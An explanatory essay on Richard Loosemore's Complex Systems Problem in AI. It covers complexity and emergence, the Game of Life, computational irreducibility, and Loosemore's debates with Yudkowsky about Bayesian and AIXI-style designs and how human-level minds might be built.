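# The Complex Systems Problem in AI and the argument that current methods hit a ceiling

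## Complex systems and three claims about them in AI

The Complex Systems Problem is an argument about how people try to build artificial intelligence (AI). The argument is that if intelligence arises from a great many parts that interact in tangled ways, engineers who choose those parts by reasoning back from the behaviour they want will get stuck below human level. Richard Loosemore, who wrote on both AI and cognitive psychology, named the problem in the 2000s. People often confuse it with the claims that human-level AI is impossible and that progress towards it must slow as the systems grow more intricate. The word "complex" is used in all three, but not always with the same meaning.

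### Complex, complicated, chaotic, random

In Loosemore's sense, a complex system has many interacting parts, and its overall behaviour shows regularities that nobody knows how to derive from the local rules, which determine how each part responds to its neighbours. Loosemore called the lack of any analytic way to derive the global regularities from the local rules, or the rules from the regularities, the global-local disconnect.

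Researchers have no agreed definition of a complex system. Amaral and Ottino (2004), in *Complex systems and networks*, joked that ten researchers would produce at least eleven definitions. Wiesner and Ladyman (2019), in *Measuring complexity*, offer a checklist. A complex system has many elements and many interactions, some disorder, feedback from earlier interactions to later ones, and openness to its surroundings. These conditions give rise to at least one further feature, such as self-organisation, adaptive behaviour or memory. Their checklist covers properties of the system itself, whereas Loosemore's definition concerns what a person can work out about it, and a system could meet one without the other.

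Amaral and Ottino distinguish complex systems from merely complicated ones, such as a Boeing 747-400, which has about three million parts, not counting fasteners. Each part has a fixed role and obeys rules that engineers understand. One defect in a critical place can stop the whole machine, so designers build in spares. Amaral and Ottino count a flock of migrating geese as complex, even though it has far fewer members than the airliner has parts, because no goose directs the others, the formation keeps changing, and any bird can take the lead. In *Engineering complex systems*, Ottino applies this distinction to engineering, which consists of assembling pieces that work in specific ways. Engineers made the components of the web and the power grid, but they never planned how the components would connect.

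In a chaotic system, small differences at the start soon become large ones. Weather forecasts fail beyond a certain horizon, even with excellent equations, because the measurements are never exact. Even a very simple system can be chaotic, such as a pendulum hanging from another pendulum, whose equations physicists know completely. A system can also be both chaotic and complex. Wiesner and Ladyman, for example, treat the weather and climate system as complex.

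Random events are predictable in large numbers. We can estimate how many heads will turn up in a million coin tosses, even though we can't predict any single toss. *Complexity and Philosophy* puts complex systems between order and disorder. Their parts have some independence, so the whole is hard to predict, but they also affect one another, so the whole is not random and the statistics of independent events do not apply.

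In *Loosemore's Collected Writings on SL4*, Loosemore (2006) drew similar distinctions from the builder's point of view. When someone connects many simple adaptive units and switches them on, Loosemore wrote, the result is usually chaos, though sometimes the system locks into one state. A small and interesting remainder shows ordered behaviour, and Loosemore called only these systems "complex".

### An example: Conway's Game of Life

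The British mathematician John Conway devised the Game of Life in 1970. It has no players. It runs on an endless grid of square cells, each either live or dead, and each cell has eight neighbours, counting diagonals. At every step all the cells change together by these rules:

- A live cell with two or three live neighbours stays alive.
- A dead cell with exactly three live neighbours comes alive.
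- Every other cell is dead at the next step.

Here is one small pattern, the glider, over four steps (# marks a live cell):

```
 start      step 1     step 2     step 3     step 4

. # . .    . . . .    . . . .    . . . .    . . . .
. . # .    # . # .    . . # .    . # . .    . . # .
# # # .    . # # .    # . # .    . . # #    . . . #
. . . .    . # . .    . # # .    . # # .    . # # #
```

In the first step, the top cell and the bottom-left cell die because they have only one live neighbour each. Two dead cells, one at the left of the second row and one just below the middle of the third, have exactly three live neighbours, so they come alive. The other three live cells survive. Each later step also removes two cells and adds two. After four steps the original shape reappears one square down and one to the right, and it keeps moving this way until it meets something.

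None of the five original live cells has stayed alive throughout. The pattern travels, although the rules contain nothing about that pattern or about movement. Anyone can check a drawn glider with a pencil in a few minutes, but it is hard to know beforehand that the rules allow one.

Richard Guy found the glider in 1969, while Conway's group was tracking another five-cell pattern, the R-pentomino. The R-pentomino takes 1,103 steps to settle down, by which time it has grown to 116 live cells and sent out six gliders. A seven-cell pattern called the acorn takes 5,206 steps. Conway conjectured that no finite pattern could grow forever and offered fifty dollars for a proof or disproof. Within the year, a team at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology led by Bill Gosper disproved it with a "gun" that fires a new glider every thirty steps. As late as 2018, an enthusiast found a small spaceship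 (a pattern that travels, as the glider does) that moves like a chess knight, the first new direction of travel for a small spaceship in 48 years.

Loosemore used Life to illustrate the disconnect. He thought that no equations exist that would take in Conway's rules and produce descriptions of all the regular forms, including the glider guns. This is an unproven mathematical judgement, though a theorem discussed below comes close to it.

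The appearance of patterns such as gliders is usually called emergence, but the word is used in different ways. Loosemore used it for regularities that nobody can derive from the local rules, whereas Krakauer, Krakauer and Mitchell (2025), in *Large Language Models and Emergence*, require a new, shorter description of a system that leaves out the small-scale detail and still predicts the system's behaviour. Their example is fluid dynamics, in which an engineer can work with the pressure and mass of water and ignore its molecules. "A glider moves one square diagonally every four steps" is a description of this kind. Writers on language models often use the word more loosely, for an ability that appears suddenly as a model gets bigger. Krakauer and colleagues object that suddenness is neither necessary nor sufficient for emergence.

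They also make a distinction that limits how far Life can serve as a model of a mind. In crystals and fluids, structure arises from simple, nearly identical parts following simple rules. In brains, economies and language models, much of the structure comes from a rich environment, and learning or evolution adjusts the parts individually. Life belongs in the first group because its cells are all alike and nothing enters from outside once the game has begun. On a strict reading of Wiesner and Ladyman's checklist, it would not count as a complex system. Life proves that simple local rules can have global consequences their author did not foresee, but showing that intelligence works the same way would take separate evidence.

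### Three meanings of "cannot be predicted from the rules"

People who say a system's behaviour cannot be predicted from its rules may mean any of three things, and the differences matter for AI.

They may mean that nobody has a formula. Newton could show that an inverse-square law of gravity makes planets move in ellipses, without stepping through the orbit moment by moment. Nobody has a comparable derivation of 1,103 from Conway's rules and the R-pentomino. That mathematicians haven't found one so far doesn't by itself rule out their finding one later.

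They may mean, more strongly, that no shortcut exists. The physicist Stephen Wolfram, in *A New Kind of Science*, calls this computational irreducibility, meaning that predicting what the system will do takes almost as many steps of computation as the system itself goes through. Unlike chaos, it limits prediction even for somebody who knows the rules and the starting state perfectly. *Undecidability and Intractability in Theoretical Physics* (Wolfram, 1985) shows how much work a shortcut can save in a cellular automaton, which is any grid of cells with local rules like those of Life. If the pattern simply repeats, one can find the state of a cell after 1,000,000 steps in about the time it takes to read that seven-digit number. If the automaton is irreducible, finding it takes on the order of a million steps of work, and each digit added to the number multiplies that work by ten.

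The proof that irreducible systems exist is short. Some systems are universal, which means they can imitate any computer if given a suitable starting state. Wolfram supposes that some machine could always finish ahead of a universal system. The universal system could imitate that machine, so the machine would have to outrun itself, which is impossible. Wolfram's further claim, that irreducibility is common in nature, is a conjecture. Even in a universal system, many particular questions are easy to answer. For example, Life is universal, but a lone glider moves one square diagonally every four steps, so after four million steps it will have moved a million squares.

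The third possible meaning is that no procedure can settle the question. Streams of gliders can act as signals, and collisions between them as logic gates, so people have built working computers inside Life, including one that plays *Tetris*. This means that a question about any computer program can be turned into a question about a Life pattern. Alan Turing proved in 1936 that no procedure can tell, for every program, whether it will eventually stop. It follows that no procedure can tell, for every starting pattern in Life, whether some given pattern will ever appear. Running the game can show that the pattern does appear, but if it has not appeared after a billion steps, it may still appear later. Mathematicians call such questions undecidable. Wolfram's typical example is whether a pattern will die out, start to repeat, or grow for ever.

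Undecidability requires unlimited time and space. A finite board has only so many arrangements of cells, so the game must eventually repeat itself. Wolfram notes that its fate is then always computable, though the computation may be hopelessly long. Every real computer is finite, so undecidability strictly applies only to idealised machines, but the lack of a shortcut still matters in practice.

Loosemore's argument does not need undecidability, and Loosemore told critics that it did not rest on theorems about computation. The lack of a formula linking rules to behaviour is already a serious problem for a designer, because such a formula would let them work back from the behaviour they want to the rules that produce it. Running the system only shows what a given set of rules does.

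### Unpredictable in detail, regular on average

A system can be unpredictable in all three of these senses and still behave regularly when measured coarsely. An office room holds about 10²⁵ molecules of air. Sornette and Osorio (2010), in *Prediction*, point out that the path of any one molecule becomes unpredictable after a few collisions, while the air as a whole obeys a simple law, pV = nRT. This law, which can be used without tracking individual molecules, states that pressure times volume equals the amount of gas times its temperature times a constant.

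A gas is an easy case, though. Its molecules are nearly independent of one another, so their differences average out, much as they do with coin tosses. The parts of a complex system depend on each other, and it is fair to doubt that their averages will be so well behaved. Israeli and Goldenfeld, in *On computational irreducibility and the predictability of complex physical systems*, tested this on the 256 simplest cellular automata, which consist of a single row of cells, each either 0 or 1, that responds only to itself and its two neighbours. For each automaton they looked for a way to lump cells into blocks, throw away most of the information in each block, and find a simpler rule that the blocks would obey exactly. The condition is

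$$C\left(f_A^{\,T\cdot t}\, a(0)\right) = f_B^{\,t}\, C\left(a(0)\right)$$

where a(0) is the starting row, f_A is one step of the original rule, C is the lumping, f_B is one step of the simpler rule, and T is the number of original steps that match one step of the simpler rule. In words: running the detailed system and then blurring the result must give the same answer as blurring the start and running the simpler system.

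They succeeded with 240 of the 256. Rule 146, for instance, produces patterns that look random, but its large-scale behavior is simple. If its cells are grouped in threes and each block counts as 1 only when all three cells are 1, the blocks obey rule 128, under which runs of 1s shrink steadily from both ends.

Israeli and Goldenfeld acknowledge limits to their result. Only one of the 256 rules, rule 110, had been proven irreducible, and the predictable version they found for it predicts almost nothing. It tracks a single five-cell sequence that rule 110 never produces, and correctly predicts that the sequence will be absent. For the 16 rules they could not coarse-grain, they could not tell whether the obstacle was a lack of computing power or something more fundamental. A system that is irreducible in detail can therefore still follow a simple law at a coarser level, but that law may not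 cover the quantity of interest.

Sornette and Osorio also report that strong interactions among the many parts of a turbulent fluid can make its large-scale motion more predictable, because the flow organises itself into lasting vortices. In *Can AI Solve Science?*, Wolfram accepts that every irreducible system contains infinitely many "pockets of computational reducibility", and says they are what makes science possible. An engineer might therefore be unable to trace how an AI system arrives at any one answer, but still be able to use measurements of smaller versions to forecast accurately how often its answers will be right.

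### Where the dispute took place

The argument developed on mailing lists. In August 2006 Loosemore set it out at length on SL4, a list devoted to superhuman machine intelligence. His main opponent there was Eliezer Yudkowsky, a writer on the risks of advanced AI, who favoured designs built around Bayesian inference, the method of revising beliefs by the rules of probability. Loosemore answered that such a design assumes the small parts of a mind must reason soundly under uncertainty because one hopes the finished mind will. He argued that complex systems hardly ever look the same at both levels, so a mind that did would be a rare exception.

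Loosemore compared the Bayesians to followers of the ancient astronomer Ptolemy, who described the planets' motions by adding circles upon circles and mistook the description for the mechanism. Yudkowsky offered to show how Bayesian methods, given infinite computing power, would handle any three subtleties of intelligence of Loosemore's choosing. Loosemore thought the offer proved the comparison right, since Ptolemy's scheme could have fitted any orbit with infinitely many circles. The exchange did not settle much. Yudkowsky was defending a standard for ideal reasoning, while Loosemore was asking what would happen if someone built a finite machine that had to learn its own concepts from the world.

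In the discussion on SL4, Yudkowsky hoped for a guarantee that an advanced AI would be friendly to people. Loosemore argued that an absolute guarantee is impossible if working minds are complex systems, though there might be other grounds for confidence. Loosemore also granted that this premise could be false, and said that would be extraordinarily interesting.

Loosemore set out the argument formally in "Complex Systems, Artificial Intelligence and Theoretical Psychology". By his own citation, the paper appeared in 2007 in the proceedings of a 2006 workshop on artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning a system able to do the full range of intellectual work that people do. Ben Goertzel and Pei Wang edited the volume. The dispute continued through 2007 on a separate AGI mailing list, where much of it concerned what counts as "explaining" a pattern in the Game of Life.

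### The method claim, the impossibility claim and the slowdown claim

Loosemore made a claim about method, that if intelligent systems are complex, the usual way of designing AI will not produce them. On SL4, Loosemore answered the question of whether this made AGI impossible with "NO!" Loosemore believed that other approaches would work and wanted researchers to change course.

The impossibility claim goes much further because it rules out every method. Its best-known defenders are Landgrebe and Smith, who argue in *Why Machines Will Never Rule the World* that human intelligence is a capability of a complex dynamic system, the brain and nervous system. They hold that nobody can model such a system mathematically in a way that would let it run inside a computer.

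Microsoft co-founder Paul Allen and computer scientist Mark Greaves made the slowdown claim in 2011. They described a "complexity brake", in which intelligence turns out to be more intricate as scientists learn more about it, and each further advance becomes harder. Here "complex" means something close to what Amaral and Ottino call complicated. The claim doesn't depend on a global-local disconnect, and it allows that human-level AI will eventually arrive.

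If Landgrebe and Smith are right that human-level AI is impossible, then present methods will fail, as Loosemore concludes. But Loosemore could be right even if they are wrong. Suppose a company reached human-level AI by a process in which nobody worked out the parts from the behaviour they wanted. That would refute Landgrebe and Smith, but Loosemore could reply that the company had avoided the method under attack. If a team instead derived a complete design on paper, built it, and found that it worked at human level, Loosemore would be wrong too. Neither success would refute Allen and Greaves, because their claim is about the pace of progress, and the last stage might still have been slow and expensive.

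Steady progress is evidence against the claim that complexity slows AI development, but it can't rule out a hard limit later on, so the impossibility claim could still be true after many years of progress. A slowdown would be weaker evidence than it looks, because all three claims predict one at some point and a shortage of money or chips would also cause one.

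## Does intelligence depend on tangled interactions between parts?

Loosemore's claim about method rests on a claim about minds, that any system as intelligent as a person will be a complex system. If this is false, people building AI have no special reason to worry about a global-local disconnect. Loosemore (2005), in *The Relevance of Complex Systems*, made the case in a message to Yudkowsky on SL4 in September 2005, and reprinted it in the long posting of August 2006. With some details that Loosemore added later, it has two premises and a conclusion:

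1. Systems that researchers recognise as complex tend to share certain low-level features. Their parts adapt, depend on one another, and respond nonlinearly (doubling the input to a part does not simply double its response).
2. Every serious proposal for an AGI contains such features once the system has to acquire its own concepts from the world.
3. An AGI will therefore probably be complex too, and its global behaviour will probably not resemble its local rules.

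This is an inference from many observed systems to one that nobody had yet built. It could fail the way "most birds fly, so this bird flies" fails for an ostrich. In a postscript to the 2006 posting, Loosemore said it was not certain that an AGI must be complex and claimed only "overwhelming indications". By 2008 Loosemore was treating the matter as a question of risk, asking how likely it is that intelligence is complex and how much researchers would lose by ignoring the problem if it turned out to be real.

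### Why Loosemore thought no proof was possible

To prove that minds are complex in Loosemore's sense, someone would have to show that a mind's intelligent behaviour cannot be derived from its mechanisms, not just fail to find a derivation. They would also need to know which mechanisms to examine, and nobody knew which ones produce human-level intelligence. Identifying them on paper from all the possible mechanisms would take exactly the kind of derivation that is impossible if minds are complex in this sense. So if the premise is true, that makes it harder to prove. Loosemore concluded that researchers could never work out the exact risk and would have to choose their methods without knowing it.

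This goes slightly too far. Mathematicians did prove that rule 110 is universal, and someone with the complete specification of a mind might prove something similar about it. That would still leave Loosemore's question open, because a universal system can be predictable in the ways its builder cares about. For example, an ordinary computer is universal apart from its limited memory, but people can still predict how it will calculate a spreadsheet.

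The word "predict" is also a problem. *Emergent Properties*, an online note on the subject, says we can know only that something is unpredictable with our current abilities. It distinguishes foreseeing an event from deducing or explaining it, and treats foresight as less important, since scientists usually invent a theory of the small parts to explain large-scale behaviour they have already seen. Foresight matters more to a designer, who needs to know what each possible mechanism would do before the machine exists. An explanation found once the machine is running comes too late to guide the choice of mechanism.

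The premise that intelligence depends on tangled interactions is easier to refute than to prove, because one counterexample would be enough. In a second message to Yudkowsky, Loosemore (2005) asked for a working system that forms more and more abstract concepts, in fields far from its original programming, without any mechanism liable to make it complex. Without such a system, or a proof, researchers can only say what would follow if the premise were true. Even Favela and Amon, who want complexity science at the centre of the study of the mind, write "if cognitive systems are indeed complex systems" in *Reframing Cognitive Science as a Complexity Science* (2023).

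### Which features make a system complex?

Loosemore explained in 2008 that the first premise was about mechanisms and not about behaviour. If someone took a census of all the systems that people have described as complex, he thought, their low-level parts would turn out to interact in "tangled and nonlinear" ways. The same year he gave a more definite list of four features:

- **Memory.** A part uses stored information about its own past in deciding what to do now.
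- **Development.** A part changes its character over time.
- **Identity.** The result of an interaction depends on which individuals take part, as well as on their types.
- **Nonlinearity.** The functions that describe the behaviour are deeply nonlinear.

Water molecules have no individual histories, so any two that meet in the same way interact in the same way. Traders in a market, by contrast, remember earlier deals, learn new tricks, distrust particular people, and may all sell at once when a price falls below some level.

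Loosemore held that nobody understands any system, natural or engineered, whose components interact in all four of these ways. People on the AGI mailing list replied with examples of systems that have all four and work much as their designers intended. By one critic's account, Loosemore then narrowed the claim to powerful AGI systems, without saying how large a system must be before the problem arises. The critic answered the narrower claim with Google's computing network, which arguably has all four features, generally works as designed and is a kind of intelligence. The Google example counts against the original claim but doesn't refute the narrower one, since the network is not an AGI and engineers may have got it working by trial and adjustment.

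The claim that tangled parts make a system complex risks being circular. If people call a system complex because they can't derive its behaviour, and call its parts tangled for the same reason, the claim is true by definition and we learn nothing about minds from it. Loosemore's looser description comes close to this, because he explained "tangled" as dependence that nobody can write down in clean equations that look solvable to a mathematician. The list of four features is better because anyone can check, for example, whether a part has memory before trying to derive the system's behaviour.

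But the list does not fit the known cases well. In Conway's Life, which Loosemore used as an example of the disconnect, a cell responds only to the present state of the board, always follows the same rule, and is interchangeable with every other cell. Life therefore has only one of the four features, nonlinearity. Three live neighbours bring a dead cell to life, but four do not. *What are Complex Systems?*, a manifesto from the University of Vermont, includes emergent behaviour in its definition of a complex system but lists nonlinear relationships and memory as "optional extras". So a system can be complex without most of Loosemore's features, and Google's network suggests that a system can have all of them and still be manageable.

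Loosemore accepted that the common features are very hard to define and that no fixed set of them always produces complexity. He claimed, as a rough empirical observation, that the more of these features a system has, the more we should expect regularities that nobody can derive. This claim is not circular, and markets and ecosystems seem to support it, but it describes only a tendency, which Loosemore did not quantify.

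What researchers learned from grids of identical cells may not carry over to brains. Loosemore's 2005 message described systems of many "more or less identical" elements, each fairly simple, with some adaptation and some influence from outside. Krakauer and colleagues point out that brains get much of their structure from a rich environment.

A different definition would make the premise easy to establish but useless to Loosemore. A speaker quoted in *complex systems research as a field and its relevance to ai* argues that the common feature of all complex systems is that they encode the world they live in, as a genome, a brain or a computer does. On this view, a hurricane's self-organising patterns are not enough to make it complex. Any mind would meet this definition, but so would an ordinary computer, which engineers design from a specification.

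### How complexity gets into an AGI

The second premise is about learning. Loosemore granted that the reasoning core of an AI system might be as predictable as any conventional program, but he expected complexity to enter where the system connects its internal symbols to things in the world.

Suppose a programmer types in the symbol CUP and some rules about cups. The program can then reason that a cup holds coffee, but the programmer has decided what counts as a cup and which facts about cups matter. Loosemore complained that AI researchers kept supplying this part of the intelligence without noticing. A machine that had to form the concept from what it saw and handled would need parts that change with experience. Each new concept would depend on earlier ones and affect how the machine interpreted later experiences.

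Loosemore expected that a design that ignored these tangled interactions would do well at first, with a few well-structured pieces of knowledge from the programmer, but would gradually seize up. He compared it to covering a gently curved surface with flat tiles, which seem to fit over a small area but cannot cover the whole surface.

Yudkowsky conceded part of this, calling the complaint "historically true" and recalling that the physicist E. T. Jaynes, a leading Bayesian, had described an imaginary robot that came with its hypotheses already formed. By Loosemore's account, Ben Goertzel, who was developing an AGI design called Novamente, readily agreed that such designs contain features that induce complexity. Even the critic who brought up Google expected self-organisation to play a large part in Novamente, and disagreed mainly about whether its designers could control it. The second premise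 was therefore less controversial than the conclusion Loosemore drew from it.

A planning program is the wrong kind of example to support this premise. It searches through possible plans for a good one, and nobody can know its answer without doing much of the same search, but its programmer can work out the search rules directly from the task. Loosemore did not want to use the difficulty of computing plans as evidence that intelligence is complex. He noted that critics could then answer that planning programs were steadily improving and that he was merely pessimistic about the rate of progress.

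### The exchange with Yudkowsky

Loosemore's main criticism of the Bayesians in 2005 was that they mistook a description of thinking for its mechanism. He complained that when the description didn't fit, they would say a sufficiently elaborate version could fit "in principle".

Yudkowsky answered that Bayesian decision theory can describe far more than beginners suppose. His offer to handle any three subtleties relied on a combination called AIXI, running with infinite computing power. AIXI adds two things to Bayesian inference. Expected utility ranks each action by the value of its possible outcomes, weighted by their probabilities. Solomonoff induction supplies the starting beliefs, by treating every computer program that could have produced the data as a hypothesis and giving shorter programs more weight:

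$$M(x)=\sum_{p\,:\,U(p)\text{ begins with }x}2^{-\ell(p)}$$

Here x is the data so far, U is a universal computer, p is a program whose output on U begins with x, and ℓ(p) is the length of p in bits. A 10-bit program gets 1,024 times the weight of a 20-bit program. The probability that the next symbol is 1 is M(x followed by 1) divided by M(x).

Yudkowsky had good reason to be confident. The sum already includes any program that can generate a given pattern in the world, and that program's share of the weight grows as other programs make wrong predictions. But no real machine can compute the sum, which runs over infinitely many programs, including some that never stop.

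Loosemore's comparison with Ptolemy is persuasive here. Enough epicycles (circles whose centres travel around other circles) can approximate almost any closed path, so a good fit is not evidence that planets are actually carried around on circles. Similarly, we cannot learn how a brain or a finite machine produces intelligence from AIXI's ability to cover any subtlety. None of Yudkowsky's replies refutes this point.

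Yudkowsky thought the comparison missed that ellipses are better than epicycles because they are simpler. If planets really moved in ellipses, but ellipses took too much computation, astronomers would have to approximate them with epicycles, and they would do it better if they knew what they were approximating. Yudkowsky gave Bayesian theory the same role as the ellipses. He used it to measure the power of an intelligence, and compared it to knowing how to measure aerodynamic lift, which does not tell anyone how to build an aeroplane but "sure helps".

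This answers part of the charge, because someone who uses Bayes as a standard of measurement has not mistaken it for a mechanism. But Yudkowsky also held that the link between symbols and the world is easy to understand in Bayesian terms, since AIXI can learn to walk across a room. That doesn't explain how a finite machine would do it.

In the second message, Loosemore refused to name any subtleties. He said his objection was "at the paradigm level" and that he had never claimed an infinitely large Bayesian computer would fail at some particular task. He compared himself to Copernicus, who could not point to any observation that Ptolemy's system failed to explain and appealed to simplicity instead. He argued that an AGI that reasoned in a Bayesian way both in its parts and as a whole would be a "freak" among complex systems, and that Occam's razor was a reason not to expect one.

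The comparison with Copernicus helps Loosemore less than he supposed. According to the astronomy textbook he quoted, Copernicus's model had at least as many circles as the older ones. Kepler's ellipses later made the model simpler, and Loosemore had no equivalent to offer. He declined to discuss other approaches to AGI until people understood his objection.

Some known systems behave alike at the level of their parts and at the level of the whole. In the early 1980s the computer scientist Judea Pearl devised networks in which each unit holds one uncertain quantity, applies the rules of probability to messages from its neighbours, and passes on the result. If the connections form a tree, with no loops, every unit ends up with exactly the probability that Bayesian inference over the whole network would give. With loops, evidence can return to a unit and be counted twice, so the result is no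 longer guaranteed to be exact. Loosemore could fairly answer that loops are the kind of tangled interaction he meant, and that a person had to choose what each unit stood for.

### Emergence as an explanation

During the exchange, Yudkowsky asked for one technical insight from "chaos theory" that would improve guesses about specific outcomes. Loosemore objected that chaos theory was a different subject. Yudkowsky also said he might find, after studying complexity theory, that he should have studied it sooner, but he had to decide where to spend his limited time.

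Yudkowsky developed this complaint in his 2007 essay *The Futility of Emergence*. He objects to offering "emergence" itself as the explanation, but not to saying that something "emerges from" a specific model, as chemistry emerges from interactions between atoms. He argues that someone who learns that intelligence is emergent can't make any new predictions about minds, because the hypothesis contains no internal model to reason with.

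*Is Emergence Magic?*, a 2025 reply, accuses Yudkowsky of attacking weak versions of the idea and ignoring its leading proponents. It quotes an exchange in which a reader offered superconductivity as a perfect example of emergence. Yudkowsky agreed, but added that non-superconductivity is emergent too. Because the label applies to metals whether or not they superconduct, it can't be used to predict which ones will.

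Loosemore could accept all of this. He was warning that designers would be unable to tell which arrangements of parts produce intelligence, not trying to explain intelligence by calling it complex. His warning is consistent with the fact that unintelligent systems can be complex too. Yudkowsky's criticism does show that the premise is of limited use, since it gives designers a reason to distrust certain designs but doesn't help them find a better one.

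### A partly complex mind

Loosemore later stated the argument more modestly. In the book chapter "The Complex Cognitive Systems Manifesto", he held that the human cognitive system is almost certainly a *partial* complex system. Most of a mind might work in ways that people can understand, with a small remainder that they cannot derive.

This is easier to believe, but it leaves open whether the remainder matters. The fan in a desktop computer stirs up turbulent air, and nobody can derive the path of each eddy from the laws of fluid motion. The eddies don't affect the computer's arithmetic, which depends only on the average cooling. But if nobody could derive how a car's steering would respond, that would matter even if every other part were ordinary.

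Loosemore therefore needs a further premise, that the complexity affects the abilities that make a system intelligent and does not average out. He supports the first half by arguing that the tangled mechanisms are the ones that acquire concepts, and that a machine that could not acquire concepts would not be generally intelligent. The second half has much less support. Israeli and Goldenfeld found simple large-scale rules for most of the automata they studied, although the rules did not always cover anything of interest. How well a machine learns concepts might depend only on the average behavior of its tangled parts, or it might depend on the details of their interactions. The list of features does not settle which, and the direct way to find out is to build machines that learn and measure them.

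## Could engineers design such a system?

Loosemore thought that if intelligence depends on a few mechanisms whose effects nobody can derive, engineers would be wrong to hope to build the parts that make sense first and find the others along the way. In 2008 he described an imaginary nervous system to explain why.

### The concept-builder example

In this story, evolution happens to produce a kind of unit that Loosemore called a concept-builder. The units are in permanent conflict with each other, and most are dormant at any moment. Some of the active ones produce new units, and some choose a small cluster of other units and track what it does. Loosemore called the result "organized mayhem".

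Researchers then look inside and find that much of it is orderly. Individual units seem to stand for concepts such as *chair*, *upside-down* or *desperation*, and a new unit often looks like a combination of two existing concepts. The researchers conclude that it is a sensible machine for storing and combining concepts, with some noise left over from evolution. They design a cleaner version, in which every unit has a precise meaning and new concepts form by a precise rule.

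The cleaner version fails because the conflict between its mechanisms made the original work. Loosemore compared the original to an ecology, in which competing species balance one another without cooperating. Removing some of the competing mechanisms would cause the intelligence of the whole system to collapse.

Loosemore did not expect a real mind to be this disorderly. He thought it might be 99% understandable, with 1% that seems to serve no purpose. In a blog comment the same year, he suggested that such a mind might have units for objects and actions, with plausible links between them and plausible rules for learning. It might also have a few mechanisms that maintain quantities with no meaning at the level of thought, and these would hold the system together.

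Engineers usually work out what a missing part could be by asking what it has to do. A car that won't stop, for example, needs something that resists the turning of its wheels. Loosemore claims that this reasoning doesn't help with the opaque 1%, because what those mechanisms look like has no relationship to what they do for the whole system, so an engineer would have to search through all possible mechanisms.

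Loosemore said that the example was made up. It shows how a design could fail, but not whether any real design fails that way. Goertzel raised the serious objection that AGI researchers are trying to engineer a system, not to understand a natural one. Biologists have to take the brain as it is, while engineers can look for a mind whose parts are all understandable. Loosemore's argument requires every possible human-level mind to contain opaque mechanisms, but he said only that this "may well be" true. Human minds were the only minds at that level available to study in 2008, and they could not show what other kinds would be like.

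### Three ways to proceed

Loosemore thought the concept-builder story left a designer with three options:

- Build a tidy version and hope that it works without the opaque part.
- Build a tidy version, then search for whatever it lacks.
- Copy human cognition as closely as possible, then adjust the details.

Loosemore thought most AI researchers were building tidy versions and hoping they would work. He considered Goertzel one of the more enlightened researchers, who expected to have to search for a version that worked. If the story is true of intelligence, the first approach will never succeed. Searching might, but Loosemore guessed that it could take a computer the size of a planet and as long as evolution took. He preferred to copy what evolution had already found.

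He gave no calculation for the planet-sized computer. The number of tests a search needs depends heavily on whether engineers can detect partial success. Suppose a machine lacks ten mechanisms, and there are a thousand candidates for each. If every correct choice improves the machine a little on its own, engineers can test the candidates one at a time and will need at most 10,000 tests. If nothing improves until all ten are right, they may need 1,000¹⁰ tests, or 10³⁰. At a billion tests a second, that would take about 30 trillion years.

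Loosemore's pessimism about searching requires something close to the all-or-nothing case. Evolution is evidence against it, since natural selection cannot plan ten changes that help only in combination. A path of mostly small, useful changes must have led from simple nervous systems to human ones. One possible answer is Loosemore's claim that some early design decisions confine a project to a set of designs that contains no human-level solution. Evolution started from messy systems, and there may be no similar path from a tidy one. But if so, engineers could also start from a messy system and improve it step by step, without copying people.

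Copying the human design is also difficult, because an engineer has to identify the opaque 1% before copying it, and the researchers in the story mistook it for noise. Loosemore hoped to get close enough to the human design that adjusting some parameters would make up the difference. That assumes that small adjustments near the human design produce improvements an engineer can see, which he thought would not happen in a search that began with a tidy design.

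### Working backwards from patterns to rules

In October 2007 Loosemore told the AGI mailing list that the central question of his paper was whether Conway could have written down the patterns he wanted to see in the Game of Life and then found rules that would generate them. A critic on the list had insisted that running many simulations and looking for patterns counts as predicting them. Loosemore replied that this kind of prediction would not have helped Conway work backwards from the patterns to the rules.

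Loosemore used Newton to explain the difference. Newton could arrive at the inverse-square law because compact mathematics connects it to elliptical orbits. Loosemore asked readers to imagine that orbits had a bizarre shape, produced by interactions among five million kinds of particle, and that only a simulation could reveal the shape. Newton would then have had no way to think of the right hypothesis to test.

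Loosemore found some support in physics the following year. Mile Gu and colleagues studied an idealised grid of atoms that act as magnets and influence their neighbours. They proved that some large-scale properties of the grid, even the fraction of atoms pointing one way, cannot in general be computed from the forces between the atoms. The physicist John Barrow pointed out that their grid was infinite, so the consequences for real, finite systems were unclear. Loosemore said he did not need such a strong result, because his argument required only that emergent properties be impossible to work with in practice.

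Engineers can design a system by simulating and testing every possible set of rules if there are few enough of them. In Conway's Game of Life, a cell's next state depends on its present state and on how many of its eight neighbours are live (zero to eight). That gives 2 × 9 = 18 cases, each with two possible outcomes, so there are 2¹⁸ = 262,144 sets of rules of this type. A computer could try every one and look for gliders. If the rules may also depend on *which* neighbours are live, there are 512 cases and 2⁵¹² sets of rules, a number with 155 digits. Any space of possible minds would be far too large to search this way.

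Researchers have since found a way to work backwards even when the choice is very large. They start with the picture they want and obtain local rules that produce it. Quanta Magazine's *Self-Assembly Gets Automated in Reverse of 'Game of Life'* describes a demonstration by Alexander Mordvintsev of Google, in which two clumps of pixels grow into butterflies. The butterflies collide, and one loses a wing and grows a new one. In *Differentiable Logic Cellular Automata*, Miotti, Niklasson and colleagues (2025) worked backwards to rules made of logic gates, and also recovered the rules of Life. Their method is gradient descent, which also trains neural networks and makes many small changes that each reduce the error.

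For patterns like these, the answer to Loosemore's question is yes. Loosemore had argued that without a compact explanation there would be no hope of working backwards from a pattern to its rules, and that was wrong. The method is still not a derivation, because nobody reasons from the butterfly to the rules. It also needs a target precise enough to measure errors against. A picture of a butterfly provides a target for every pixel, but it is much less obvious what the equivalent would be for intelligence.

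### Theoretical psychology

In the 2007 paper, Loosemore proposed making AI a more experimental science, which he called "theoretical psychology". He objected to teams choosing a single design based on an argument about the nature of intelligence and then spending years on it. He wanted researchers to build many systems with different local mechanisms, run them, and record how each one behaved as a whole, so that they could discover how the mechanisms and behaviour were connected.

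"The Complex Cognitive Systems Manifesto" gives a more detailed plan. Researchers would begin with a framework, a rough prototype of a complete theory of the mind. Within it they would write generators, which are programs with adjustable parameters that each produce a large set of models. They would then look for models that fit together by using "constraint relaxation", in which the models adjust to one another until they conflict as little as possible.

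The plan was meant to correct a habit Loosemore saw in psychology, that of choosing the best model of each ability separately. If researchers always do this, he argued, their models will never combine into one theory. For example, a model of reading that fits the reading experiments slightly less well than its rivals might be the only one compatible with a good model of memory, and researchers who studied reading alone would not discover this.

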